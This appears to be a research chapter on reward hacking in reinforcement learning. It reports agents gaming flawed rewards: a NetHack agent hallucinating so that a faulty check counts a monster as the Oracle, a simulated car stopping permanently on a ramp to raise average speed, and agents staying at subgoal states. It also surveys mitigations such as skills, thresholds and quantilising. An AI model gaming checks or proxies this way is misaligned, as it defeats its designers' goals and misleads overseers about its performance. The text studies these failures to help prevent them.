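### Written skills, with the score left alone

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to the missing experiment. The researchers trained agents on the unchanged game score and also measured how far the agents got in the game. Their controllers were language models that read a text description of the game and chose what to do next.

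The skills were 78 short, human-written programs for tasks such as exploring, fighting, opening doors and putting on armour. Each program presses the necessary keys until the task is done or something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health. Some agents could use only these skills, some only the game's ordinary keys, and some both. The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, with three runs for each combination.

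The table shows averages before and after training. Progress is the higher of two percentages: the share of human players who went on to win after reaching the agent's deepest dungeon level, and the share who did so after reaching its highest experience level.

| Model and actions | Score | Progress (%) | Deepest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, keys only | 22.0 → 203.1 | 0.12 → 1.54 | 1.08 → 1.46 |
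| Llama, skills only | 178.4 → 549.5 | 1.59 → 3.45 | 2.48 → 4.85 |
| Llama, both | 78.6 → 477.0 | 0.90 → 3.37 | 1.48 → 4.80 |
| Qwen, keys only | 36.3 → 334.9 | 0.29 → 1.94 | 1.17 → 1.54 |
| Qwen, skills only | 215.9 → 674.5 | 1.49 → 4.36 | 2.45 → 5.51 |
| Qwen, both | 92.0 → 612.6 | 0.94 → 3.64 | 1.81 → 4.97 |

When the agents had only the ordinary keys, training multiplied their score by about nine but took them less than half a level deeper. They had mostly learned to earn points near the top of the dungeon. With skills, the score roughly tripled and the agents got between two and three levels deeper. An untrained Llama with skills went a level deeper than a trained Llama without them but scored fewer points.

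The progress measure partly hides this difference. It uses the higher of two figures, so an agent can raise it by gaining experience on the first level without descending. That is probably why progress rose so much more than depth for the agents without skills.

The agents with skills got further even though the flawed reward was unchanged. The most likely explanation is that the score isn't badly wrong in this part of the game. The agents that went deeper also scored more points, so shallow play looks more like a local optimum than the best policy. An agent that can't find its way to the stairs has to score on the level it's on, while one that can explore and descend by choosing two skills soon learns that deeper levels give more points. After training, the Llama agent that had both skills and keys used the skills for exploring, descending and fighting especially often.

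Much of the improvement came from knowledge built into the skills. Across 14 language models with no training on the score, skills raised the average depth from 1.19 levels to 2.88. When Cupiał and colleagues removed the skills for exploring and finding stairs from one of these models, its progress fell sharply. Access to the ordinary keys reduced the loss but didn't prevent it. The study didn't include a flat agent given the same knowledge in another form, so we can't separate the effect of hierarchy from the effect of 78 programs written by people who knew the game.

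The agents with skills also experienced more of the game. All agents trained for the same number of updates, with the same number of decisions per update, but one decision to explore can cover dozens of key presses. This is a real advantage of hierarchy, and the agents with skills also learned faster per hour, but the agents without skills had less experience to learn from.

Score and depth diverged again when the researchers trained the models to imitate a stronger one before training them on the score. Compared with training on the score alone, this raised Qwen's score by half, from 674.5 to 1,015.7, but its depth only from 5.51 levels to 5.86, even with a full set of skills.

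None of these agents came near the end of the game. Cupiał and colleagues say their results don't come close to solving NetHack, and in 2026 Matthews and colleagues knew of no artificial agent that had won it. The strongest language model in the September study was GPT-5, from 2025, which reached an average depth of 5.7 levels with skills and no training. Newer models may get further.

### How Motif found the Oracle

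In the Oracle task, the NetHack Learning Environment gives the agent a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle and nothing for anything else. This reward is so rare that ordinary agents learned nothing from it. It still looks much better than the score as a reward, because an agent has to survive several levels of the dungeon to earn it.

Klissarov and colleagues added a second reward, based on a language model's opinion of what counts as progress. Their method, Motif, has three steps. First, Llama 2, a language model from Meta, read pairs of messages that the game displays, such as "The door opens." and "It's solid stone.", and said which suggested better play. It could also decline to choose. Next, the researchers trained a small network to give each message a number r, so that the probability of preferring the first message to the second is

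e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

A message with r = 2 would then beat one with r = 0 about 88 percent of the time. Finally, PPO trained a flat agent on these numbers, alone or together with the game's own reward.

Motif discards the lower half of the numbers and divides the rest by the cube of how many times the message has appeared in the current game. The second time a door opens, the agent gets an eighth of the reward, and the third time a twenty-seventh. Without this correction, agents got stuck in loops, trying to use objects that their limited set of actions didn't let them pick up.

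An agent trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and training on both did better still. The agent trained only on Motif's reward also lived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. Agents trained only on the score had evidently been stuck in a local optimum, and advice about good play let them escape it without a hierarchy.

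On the Oracle task, Motif combined with the task reward succeeded about 30 percent of the time, where earlier methods without human demonstrations had made no real progress. (Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40 percent.) Then the researchers watched the agent play and found that it almost never left the first level. Its method was as follows:

1. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
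2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, so that its character began to hallucinate and monsters appeared as other creatures.
3. It found another monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked first.
4. It stayed alive until the monster happened to look like the Oracle.

The environment checked only whether the character next to the agent looked like the Oracle, so it recorded a success and gave the agent the reward.

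### Why better exploration can uncover an exploit

Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the faulty check, because they rarely lived long enough to meet a yellow mold and had no particular reason to eat one. Motif's reward encouraged the agent to stay alive and kill monsters. Some of its highest-rated messages were questions about whether to eat a corpse, which may also have helped the agent find the flaw.

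Suppose the exploit takes four unusual steps, and an ordinary agent has a 5 percent chance of completing each one. It will complete all four about once in 160,000 games. If better exploration raises each chance to 30 percent, the agent will succeed about once in 123 games, which is often enough to learn from. Suppose the intended route takes eight equally difficult steps. The same improvement makes completing that route more than a million times more likely, but the agent will still do so only about once in 15,000 games. It will find the exploit first, and the reward will then train it to keep returning to the first level.

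Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition. An agent trained on Motif's reward alone played sensibly, and an agent trained on the Oracle reward alone did nothing useful or harmful. The exploit appeared only when an agent was trained on both, because the Oracle reward rewarded it for misusing abilities it had learned from Motif's reward.

It's hard to say whether the Oracle reward has the wrong optimum. An expert player could reach the real Oracle in most games, while the exploit depends on a yellow mold appearing. An expert might therefore earn more reward by reaching the Oracle, although the exploit apparently earned more for an agent of Motif's ability. When the researchers changed the task so that success didn't count during a hallucination, Motif still found the Oracle, but less often than it had earned the reward before.

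That change repaired the reward, and it was possible only because someone had watched the games. The researchers also removed the exploit by luck when they reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without intending to change the meaning. The resulting agent went down into the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The same rewording made no noticeable difference on the game score. A designer couldn't have predicted which wording would lead to the exploit.

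Motif has no controller and no skills, but the problem also applies to hierarchical agents if their main advantage is better exploration. HBS probably avoided it because visits to the Oracle were measured but not rewarded, so the agent had no incentive to fake one. If researchers rewarded those visits using the same faulty check, an agent with 243 mixtures of behaviour to try might well discover the yellow mold exploit too.

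## Four simulated tasks where the best-scoring policy is the wrong one

In most of the experiments so far, the intended behaviour earned more proxy reward than the exploit, or nobody measured both. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied cases where the exploit earns more. They trained agents of varying capability on flawed proxy rewards, then scored them with a separate formula for the intended outcome (the true reward). If the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls as agents become more capable, the better agents are choosing the exploit because it earns more proxy reward.

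None of these agents used hierarchical skills, so we can only infer what skills would change in such tasks. The argument is short, and most of its steps are easy to check.

### Nine flawed rewards

The experiments used four environments. In a traffic simulator, the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among cars that follow a standard model of human driving. In a COVID simulator, it tightens, relaxes or keeps the social distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In a glucose simulator, it doses insulin every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

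Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks. Some include the right objectives but weight them wrongly, some measure a different quantity from the one intended, and one measures the right quantity over too small an area.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger networks lower the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
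| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, gradually |

Network size varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain size, and the agent's behaviour changed at the same point. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions. They are a problem for anyone who monitors a system by extrapolating from smaller versions, which show little sign of them.

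Pan and colleagues also varied training length, the quality of the agent's observations and the precision of its actions, each in one environment. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the same proxy did no harm when only the network size increased. In the COVID task, more testing of the population gave the agent better information, but its true reward fell slightly while its proxy reward stayed about the same.

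In Riverraid, some agents also found a less obvious exploit, a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the clock keeps running. The proxy with the shooting penalty rewarded the plane for staying alive and not shooting, so a halted plane that never shoots would be hard to beat. The best policy for that proxy may well be this exploit, but most of the agents missed it. Larger networks mostly flew better and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the game score.

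### The car that never merges

The clearest case is a car on a ramp that has to join a busy highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards average speed. With smaller networks, the car merged and slowed the highway traffic a little, while with larger ones it stopped on the ramp permanently.

Suppose 19 cars are driving on the highway at 20 metres a second and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 18, the average speed is 18. If it stops, the average is 19 × 20 / 20 = 19, so stopping gets a higher reward. Over a kilometre of road, everyone's commute takes about 56 seconds if the car merges. If it stops, 19 drivers take 50 seconds, but the twentieth never arrives. If the simulation counts that journey as 600 seconds, the average commute is 77.5 seconds.

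In this example, stopping scores higher than merging whenever the merge would slow traffic by more than 5%. With only four cars on the highway, the merge would have to slow them by more than 20%. So the same formula could be a sound reward on a quiet road but give the wrong policy the highest score on a busy one.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compared agents trained on the proxy with agents trained on the true reward and with a base policy, in versions of three of these environments. For traffic, the base policy was a model of ordinary human driving. The table gives the true reward of each, as a median over five runs for the trained agents.

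| | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The true reward for traffic is the negative of the total commute time, and by that measure, training on average speed made the result about 25 times worse than ordinary driving. Average speed had seemed a reasonable proxy because it correlates with the true reward when people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy this way, as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the situations a base policy encounters. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so observing them doesn't reveal how inaccurate the proxy is in that case.

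These figures don't include each policy's proxy return, which is needed to tell whether the policy is optimal for a misspecified reward or only a local optimum. Pan and colleagues' charts do show the proxy reward for traffic, and it rose with network size as the true reward fell. Nobody has proved that stopping is the best possible policy for average speed, but it beats every merging policy that the smaller networks found.

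In the other environments, whether the policy is wrong depends more on what one counts as the true reward. In the COVID task, the larger network tightened restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did worse only because the true reward includes a political penalty for imposing rules before the public sees an emergency. In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, so the "misaligned" agent kept the patient safer by giving more insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed these roles, with health as the true reward. Traffic is the best test because hardly anyone would defend leaving a car on a ramp forever.

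### What finer control did

The result most relevant to the question of skills comes from varying the precision of the traffic agent's actions. Pan and colleagues rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of ε, so an output of 0.4 becomes 0 when ε is 1 but stays 0.4 when ε is 0.1. As they reduced ε with the network size fixed, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell.

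Reducing the step size from 1 to 0.1 adds policies and removes none, so the best available proxy return can't go down. Coarse control had evidently ruled out, or at least discouraged, some behaviour that scored about as well on the proxy but worse on the true reward. A set of skills also restricts the agent to coarse choices, so a designer might hope for the same protection.

But nobody chose the step size to protect against an exploit, and the proxy reward barely changed when that protection disappeared, so someone watching only the proxy would not have noticed. Pan and colleagues also don't describe how the cars behaved at each step size. Braking to a halt needs little precision, so the agents with coarse steps may have been able to stop on the ramp but not have learned to.

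### Why a controller inherits the exploit

When a reward's best policy is an exploit, the argument for expecting no improvement from a controller with a fixed set of skills rests on three premises.

1. Anything a controller does with its skills, a flat agent could do with primitive actions for the same reward. The best return with skills therefore can't exceed the best return without them.
2. The skills can reproduce the exploit.
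3. Training finds the controller with the highest proxy return.

If all three hold, the controller ends up with the exploit or with something that earns exactly as much. Skills can then change which policy is best only by leaving the exploit out. (A performance threshold changes it in another way, by altering the objective.)

The first premise is nearly true by definition. A controller's choice of action can depend on which skill is running, and therefore on the past, which a simple flat policy has no record of. This memory gives the controller no advantage, because in a Markov decision process some policy that uses only the current state does at least as well as any other. The premise requires both agents to maximise the same sum, so it doesn't cover a controller that discounts once per skill.

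Regret is the reward an agent gives up compared with the best policy. The regret formula that motivated HBS, from Fruit and Lazaric's *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017), has two terms. The first measures how far the agent is from the best controller. Under their learning algorithm, it grows only roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so the loss per decision shrinks as the agent learns. The second term is the loss from leaving behaviour out, which grows with every step.

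Matthews and colleagues wanted richer sets of skills to reduce the permanent loss, but that loss protects the designer when the best-scoring policy is an exploit. In the version of the soccer example that gives 0.3 per step for standing by the ball, scoring once every 100 steps earns an average of 0.2 per step. A controller without a skill for standing therefore earns 0.1 less per step than the best-scoring policy. Over 20,000 episodes, or two million steps, it accumulates 200,000 points of regret but scores 20,000 goals.

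If the designer adds a skill for standing, the permanent loss falls to zero. The remaining regret comes only from episodes before the controller settles on standing, so the controller scores fewer goals as it learns.

Fruit and Lazaric advise choosing skills that preserve the best average reward and keep it easy to get from any state to any other. This is sensible when the reward is sound, but if the reward has the wrong optimum, following the advice ensures that the agent can still carry out the exploit.

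### When learning stops short

The third premise is often false. Skalse, Howe and colleagues point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that reinforcement learning commonly settles on policies well below the optimum. In Half-Cheetah, a standard test with a simulated running robot, later researchers found a cartwheeling gait that exceeded earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. Every earlier agent had looked well behaved in this respect because it hadn't found the gait.

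With Pan and colleagues' smaller networks, the car merged for a similar reason. Stopping the car earned more reward, but the networks didn't learn to do it. A hierarchical agent could also behave well because it failed to find the exploit, particularly if its skills were as limiting as those in Donkey Kong seem to have been.

Designers usually add skills to make learning faster, though. Fruit and Lazaric worked this out for a square grid in which each skill moves up to *m* cells in one direction and may stop after any step. Their bounds on regret with and without skills have a ratio of about

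(1 + 2m²/d) × √(2/(m + 1))

on a large grid with sides of *d* cells. With *d* at 400 and *m* at 10, the ratio is 0.64, so the guarantee with skills is about a third better. The result concerns upper bounds on one algorithm, but the actual regret in their simulations followed the same pattern, with moderate skill lengths helping and very long ones hurting. An agent that learns faster will also reach a wrong optimum sooner.

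### Leaving the exploit out

Of the premises, designers control the second, because they can choose skills that can't reproduce the exploit, although this is harder than deleting a skill called "stand still".

Suppose the striker has no such skill but can dribble left for five steps or right for five steps. By alternating between them, it stays near the ball for the whole episode and collects the full 30 points. The RoboCup striker could do the same by repeating its move-to-the-ball skill. Designers can rule this out only if every skill that keeps the ball close runs until something irreversible happens, such as a shot.

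Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar problem when they penalised agents for choosing different actions from the base policy. In the glucose task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose eventually moved far outside the healthy range. They proved that no action-by-action penalty of this general type can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. Similarly, combining skills that are each harmless does not guarantee that the whole sequence is harmless.

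Longer commitments rule out these combinations but also make the agent clumsy. In Fruit and Lazaric's grid, skills that always move exactly *m* cells can leave the agent able to reach the next cell only by waiting for a random restart. The expected time to travel between the hardest pair of states grows by a factor of 1 + m², which is 26 for five-cell moves. A striker that can't stop until it has shot will also shoot when a defender is in the way.

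Removing one exploit may not be enough, because the next-best policy could also be an exploit. If dribbling in circles earned 0.25 a step, the striker that could not stand still would circle for 25 points instead of scoring for 20. The designer has to remove every policy that earns more than the best intended one, including those nobody has thought of.

Removing them will probably remove some good behaviour too. A car that can't stop on the ramp can't wait for a gap in the traffic, and a striker that can't hold the ball can't protect a lead. The regret formula also applies to the true reward, so a set of skills that excludes the best intended policy loses some true reward on every step. Limiting each of the car's waits to ten seconds doesn't solve this, because the controller can choose to wait again.

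A designer also has to recognise an exploit before excluding it. Pan and colleagues tested whether software could do this by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector gave a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one; guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. One detector reached 89 percent in a traffic bottleneck but 45 percent in the COVID task. Another reached 88 percent in the COVID task but 57 percent on the proxy that measured speed near the merge. Every detector they tabulated scored about 60 percent or less on at least one of five tasks.

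### When no policy can exploit the proxy

Skalse and colleagues studied when a proxy reward can be good enough that the choice of skills doesn't matter. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that an agent could improve on the proxy while getting worse at the real task.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is safe, because a more valuable combination of rooms never gets a lower proxy reward than a less valuable one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the other two.

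This result for the two-room proxy depends on the robot following one of a finite list of plans. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can also choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

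Two rewards can rank a set of skills in the same order but give different rankings once a controller can choose between the skills at random. Suppose a controller has three skills that each last a whole episode, with true values of 10, 6 and 0 and proxy values of 10, 3 and 0. Tossing a coin between the best skill and the worst averages 5 on both measures. This is better than the middle skill under the proxy, where that skill scores 3, but worse under the true reward, where it scores 6.

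For any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, some proxy is always unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. This more favourable case includes a controller that makes fixed choices from a short list of long skills, because it has only finitely many policies. The theorem only shows that such a proxy exists, so a designer can't assume that one they have already written qualifies.

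The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. In the coin-toss example, full optimisation would do no harm because both rewards agree on the best skill. Laidlaw and colleagues object that hardly any realistic proxy could pass the test, so they compare the result with a base policy instead. Still, Skalse and colleagues reach the same practical conclusion as the argument about controllers. They write that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting the available policies or the optimisation, unless one gives up optimising a reward altogether.

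### Paying for the means as well as the end

The soccer task rewards being near the ball, which is useful only because it can lead to a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small reward of this kind can ruin the result.

The example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches a stepping stone, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

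Let ε be 1/100 and M be 20. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. This is the best the agent can do. The worst is to stay on the stepping stone and lose 1 on every step.

Now suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each step on the stepping stone, because it leads to the goal. The cycle earns 21 in proxy reward, or about 0.21 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy stays there forever, which is the worst possible policy by the true reward. Even a reward of 0.2, a hundredth of the reward for the goal, makes staying score higher than the cycle.

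Marklund and colleagues generalise this by mixing the true reward r with V, the long-run value of each state under the best policy:

proxy = (1 − β)r + βV

They proved that however small β is, as long as it doesn't shrink towards zero, the proxy leads to the worst policy in this example once M is large enough and ε small enough. They suggest the danger arises more generally when the agent can't revisit the rewarding states often but can easily stay in states that lead to them. Potential-based shaping would use the same knowledge safely, because an agent gains no shaping reward by staying put.

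Rewards learned from people can have this flaw without anyone intending it. People comparing two short clips of an agent's behaviour may prefer the one that seems more likely to lead to a good outcome, and a standard learning method will treat that expectation as immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues cite an agent trained on a learned reward in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of continuing towards the key.

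Hierarchical agents are particularly at risk of this, because designers often define skills by subgoals, such as reaching the ladder or the ball. A skill that ends at a subgoal gives the controller an easy way to return or stay there, unlike a skill that passes through the subgoal and ends only at the goal. If the designer also rewards the agent for reaching subgoals, the controller has both an incentive to exploit that reward and an easy way to do it.

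### Holding the agent back

Skills limit which policies an agent can express. Another approach limits how strongly it optimises. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved that such a limit can make even a very poor proxy useful. Their agent chooses a probability for each policy so as to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from a starting distribution)

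where λ sets the strength of optimisation. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e raised to the power of λ times its proxy return, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the starting distribution covers 100 equally likely soccer policies. One stands by the ball and earns 30 points, nine each score a goal and earn 20, and 90 achieve nothing and earn 0.

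| Strength λ | Stands by the ball | Scores | Achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Mild optimisation mostly removes the useless policies, and the striker scores five times as often as it did before training. The gain is this large because the scoring policies outnumber the exploit nine to one. Stronger optimisation favours the exploit until the striker scores less often than it did before training.

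The theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, starts from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. If some of these policies are in fact likely to differ in quality, then however tight the limit on how much information the proxy carries about the true reward, some proxy and some λ above zero do better than the starting point. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a given designer's proxy is one of the useful ones, or give a way to find the right λ.

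Marklund and colleagues argue for holding the agent back instead of improving the reward, based on a second theorem about how much information a safe reward must contain. In simplified terms, the minimum grows as it becomes rarer for an outcome to be both acceptable and achievable. If an acceptable result is worth 0.5, optimising an arbitrary reward yields about 0.01, and any particular outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues expect vastly larger figures for complex systems, but they base these on rough guesses about how many outcomes matter. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other or, in an extended version, nothing about outcomes outside its group of similar ones.

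Laidlaw and colleagues tested a practical way to restrain agents. They kept the flawed proxy but subtracted a penalty for entering situations that the base policy rarely reaches. In traffic, the best version raised the true reward from −2.28 thousand for ordinary driving to −1.15 thousand, most of the way to the −0.93 thousand of an agent trained on the true reward. In the COVID task, the best version closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward.

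In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) went further by training agents against the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. That reward can be arbitrarily low in situations the base policy never reaches, so the agent has a strong incentive to avoid them. Their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method in every environment tested.

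These penalties work much like a well-chosen set of skills, since both keep the agent close to behaviour that people already understand. The two approaches also share a weakness. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, but a designer who could measure the true reward that easily would need a proxy less.

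## Agents that settle for enough: thresholds, quantilising and early stopping

Penalties like those of Laidlaw and colleagues keep an agent close to familiar behaviour. An agent can also hold back once its reward reaches a performance threshold, which defines how much is enough. Designers use thresholds for two opposite purposes. A high threshold makes small, safe rewards worthless, so the agent has to look for something better, as the soccer striker did at 0–1. Designers set a low threshold in the hope that the agent will stop before it reaches the extreme behaviour that earns the most proxy reward.

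### When a high threshold helps

Suppose an exploit always returns 4, while the intended behaviour returns 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. An agent that maximises expected return compares 4 with 0.3 × 10 = 3 and picks the exploit. An agent that maximises its chance of reaching a threshold compares these probabilities instead:

| Threshold | Exploit reaches it | Intended behaviour reaches it | Agent's choice |
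|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | always | 30% | Exploit |
| 5 | never | 30% | Intended behaviour |
| 12 | never | never | No preference |

Any threshold above 4 and up to 10 leads to the intended behaviour. How much this helps depends on why the success rate is 0.3. If the agent is just inexperienced, practice may be enough, because the intended behaviour is worth more than the exploit once it succeeds more than 40 percent of the time. But if nobody could succeed more than 30 percent of the time, the proxy has the wrong optimum. A threshold of 5 still leads to the intended behaviour in that case, because it changes what the agent maximises.

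This works only if something caps the exploit's return below the threshold. An exploit that returned 8 half the time and 0 otherwise would still average 4, but it would reach 5 more often than the intended behaviour does. The designer would then need a threshold above 8. If the agent can repeat the original exploit, two rounds return 8 and three return 12. With unlimited time, the agent can pass any threshold, as a camper in NetHack could.

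What the threshold applies to also matters. In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) studied agents that choose repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. ("Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for a good enough result.) They distinguished a threshold on an option's average reward from a threshold on the reward the agent receives. In the example above, only a threshold on the return of each episode can single out the intended behaviour, because the exploit has a higher average and so meets any threshold on the average that the intended behaviour meets.

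For normally distributed rewards, Reverdy and colleagues show that the option most likely to reach a threshold M is the one with the highest value of

(m − M) / σ

where m is the option's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Take an exploit with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and an intended behaviour with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 4. With M at 6, the exploit passes about 2 percent of the time and the intended behaviour about 23 percent. The intended behaviour wins because its results vary more. If the exploit were a bug that usually failed but occasionally paid a fortune, a high threshold would favour the bug.

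A high threshold also makes an agent reckless. Missing the threshold by a little is as bad as missing it by a lot, so an agent with a threshold of 5 is indifferent between a gamble that returns 10 or 0 and one that returns 10 or −100 at the same odds.

The designer therefore has to know the highest return an exploit can get and roughly what good behaviour returns. Reverdy and colleagues treat the threshold as a free parameter and assume that at least one option meets it. The designer can measure the return of a known exploit and set the threshold above it, but can only guess whether a threshold of 5 is high enough to rule out an exploit nobody has thought of.

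### Choosing at random from the best

In the same example, a threshold of 3 leads to the exploit because the exploit is certain to pass. An agent with a lower threshold still optimises just as much, because it maximises the probability of passing. It may put great effort into raising that probability from 99 to 99.9 percent.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilising as a different way to hold an agent back. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of behaviour that people trust, such as a collection of human demonstrations. It ranks the behaviours by proxy return, keeps the top share q, and picks one at random, weighted by how common each was in the original distribution.

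Quantilising makes no behaviour more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. With q at 10 percent, something that people do once in a thousand episodes happens at most once in a hundred. If the trusted behaviour causes an average loss of k through effects the reward leaves out, and those effects are never gains, the quantiliser's average loss from them is at most k/q.

The 100 soccer policies from the previous section show how this works. One stands by the ball and earns 30 points, nine score and earn 20 each, and 90 earn nothing.

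| Top share kept (q) | Stands by the ball | Scores | Achieves nothing | Average proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 9% | 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2% | 18% | 80% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 0% | 21 |
| 2% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25 |
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 30 |

With q at 10 percent, the striker scores 90 percent of the time. The gradual weighting that Marklund and colleagues analysed never gets above about 52 percent with these policies, whatever its strength. Quantilising does better here because it treats every policy above the cut-off alike, so the exploit's extra 10 points don't make it more likely to be chosen.

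### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses quantilising in a model where every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the observed reward, which equals the true reward in most states but can differ from it by any amount in corrupt states. The paper's examples include the CoastRunners lagoon and a household robot that gets maximum observed reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor.

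If any state can be corrupt in any way, no agent can do well. Every world has a counterpart in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r but the corruption produces the same observations. Because the agent can't tell the two apart, it behaves identically in both, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. The robot, for example, can't know whether the shower reward or the cake-baking reward is false.

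Everitt and colleagues therefore also assumed that at most a share c of the states is corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common. Specifically, for any level δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states has a reward of δ or more. Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward can end up permanently in a corrupt state. So can a more careful agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, because it cannot tell from its observations which states are corrupt.

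Their quantiliser visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least a share 1 − δ of all states qualifies and at most a share c is corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt state is at most c/(1 − δ). Any other choice gives a true reward of at least δ. The average true reward is therefore at least

δ × (1 − c/(1 − δ))

A higher cut-off raises the first factor and lowers the second. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √c, which guarantees (1 − √c)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the cut-off is about 0.97 and the agent gets at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. If one in 25 is corrupt, the cut-off is 0.8 and the guarantee falls to 0.64.

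The experiments used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, got stuck on the corrupt tile, and a version that chose its actions more randomly did little better. The table gives average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

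| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning, more random | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

An agent that picked at random among the high-reward tiles would average about 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goal tiles. The results are close to this for two and four goal tiles but not for one. All three cut-offs lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so with one goal tile they admit the same two tiles and, by the definition, should have performed equally well. They didn't, so the program probably departed from the definition in some way. Everitt and colleagues note that the best cut-off varied but don't explain why. The guarantee of 0.64 doesn't apply to this grid, since most of its tiles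 are poor.

Some runs also fail completely, which the averages don't show. With four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, about one run in five should end with the agent staying on the corrupt tile. Quantilising makes the exploit less likely, but an agent that picks it does no better than a Q-learning agent.

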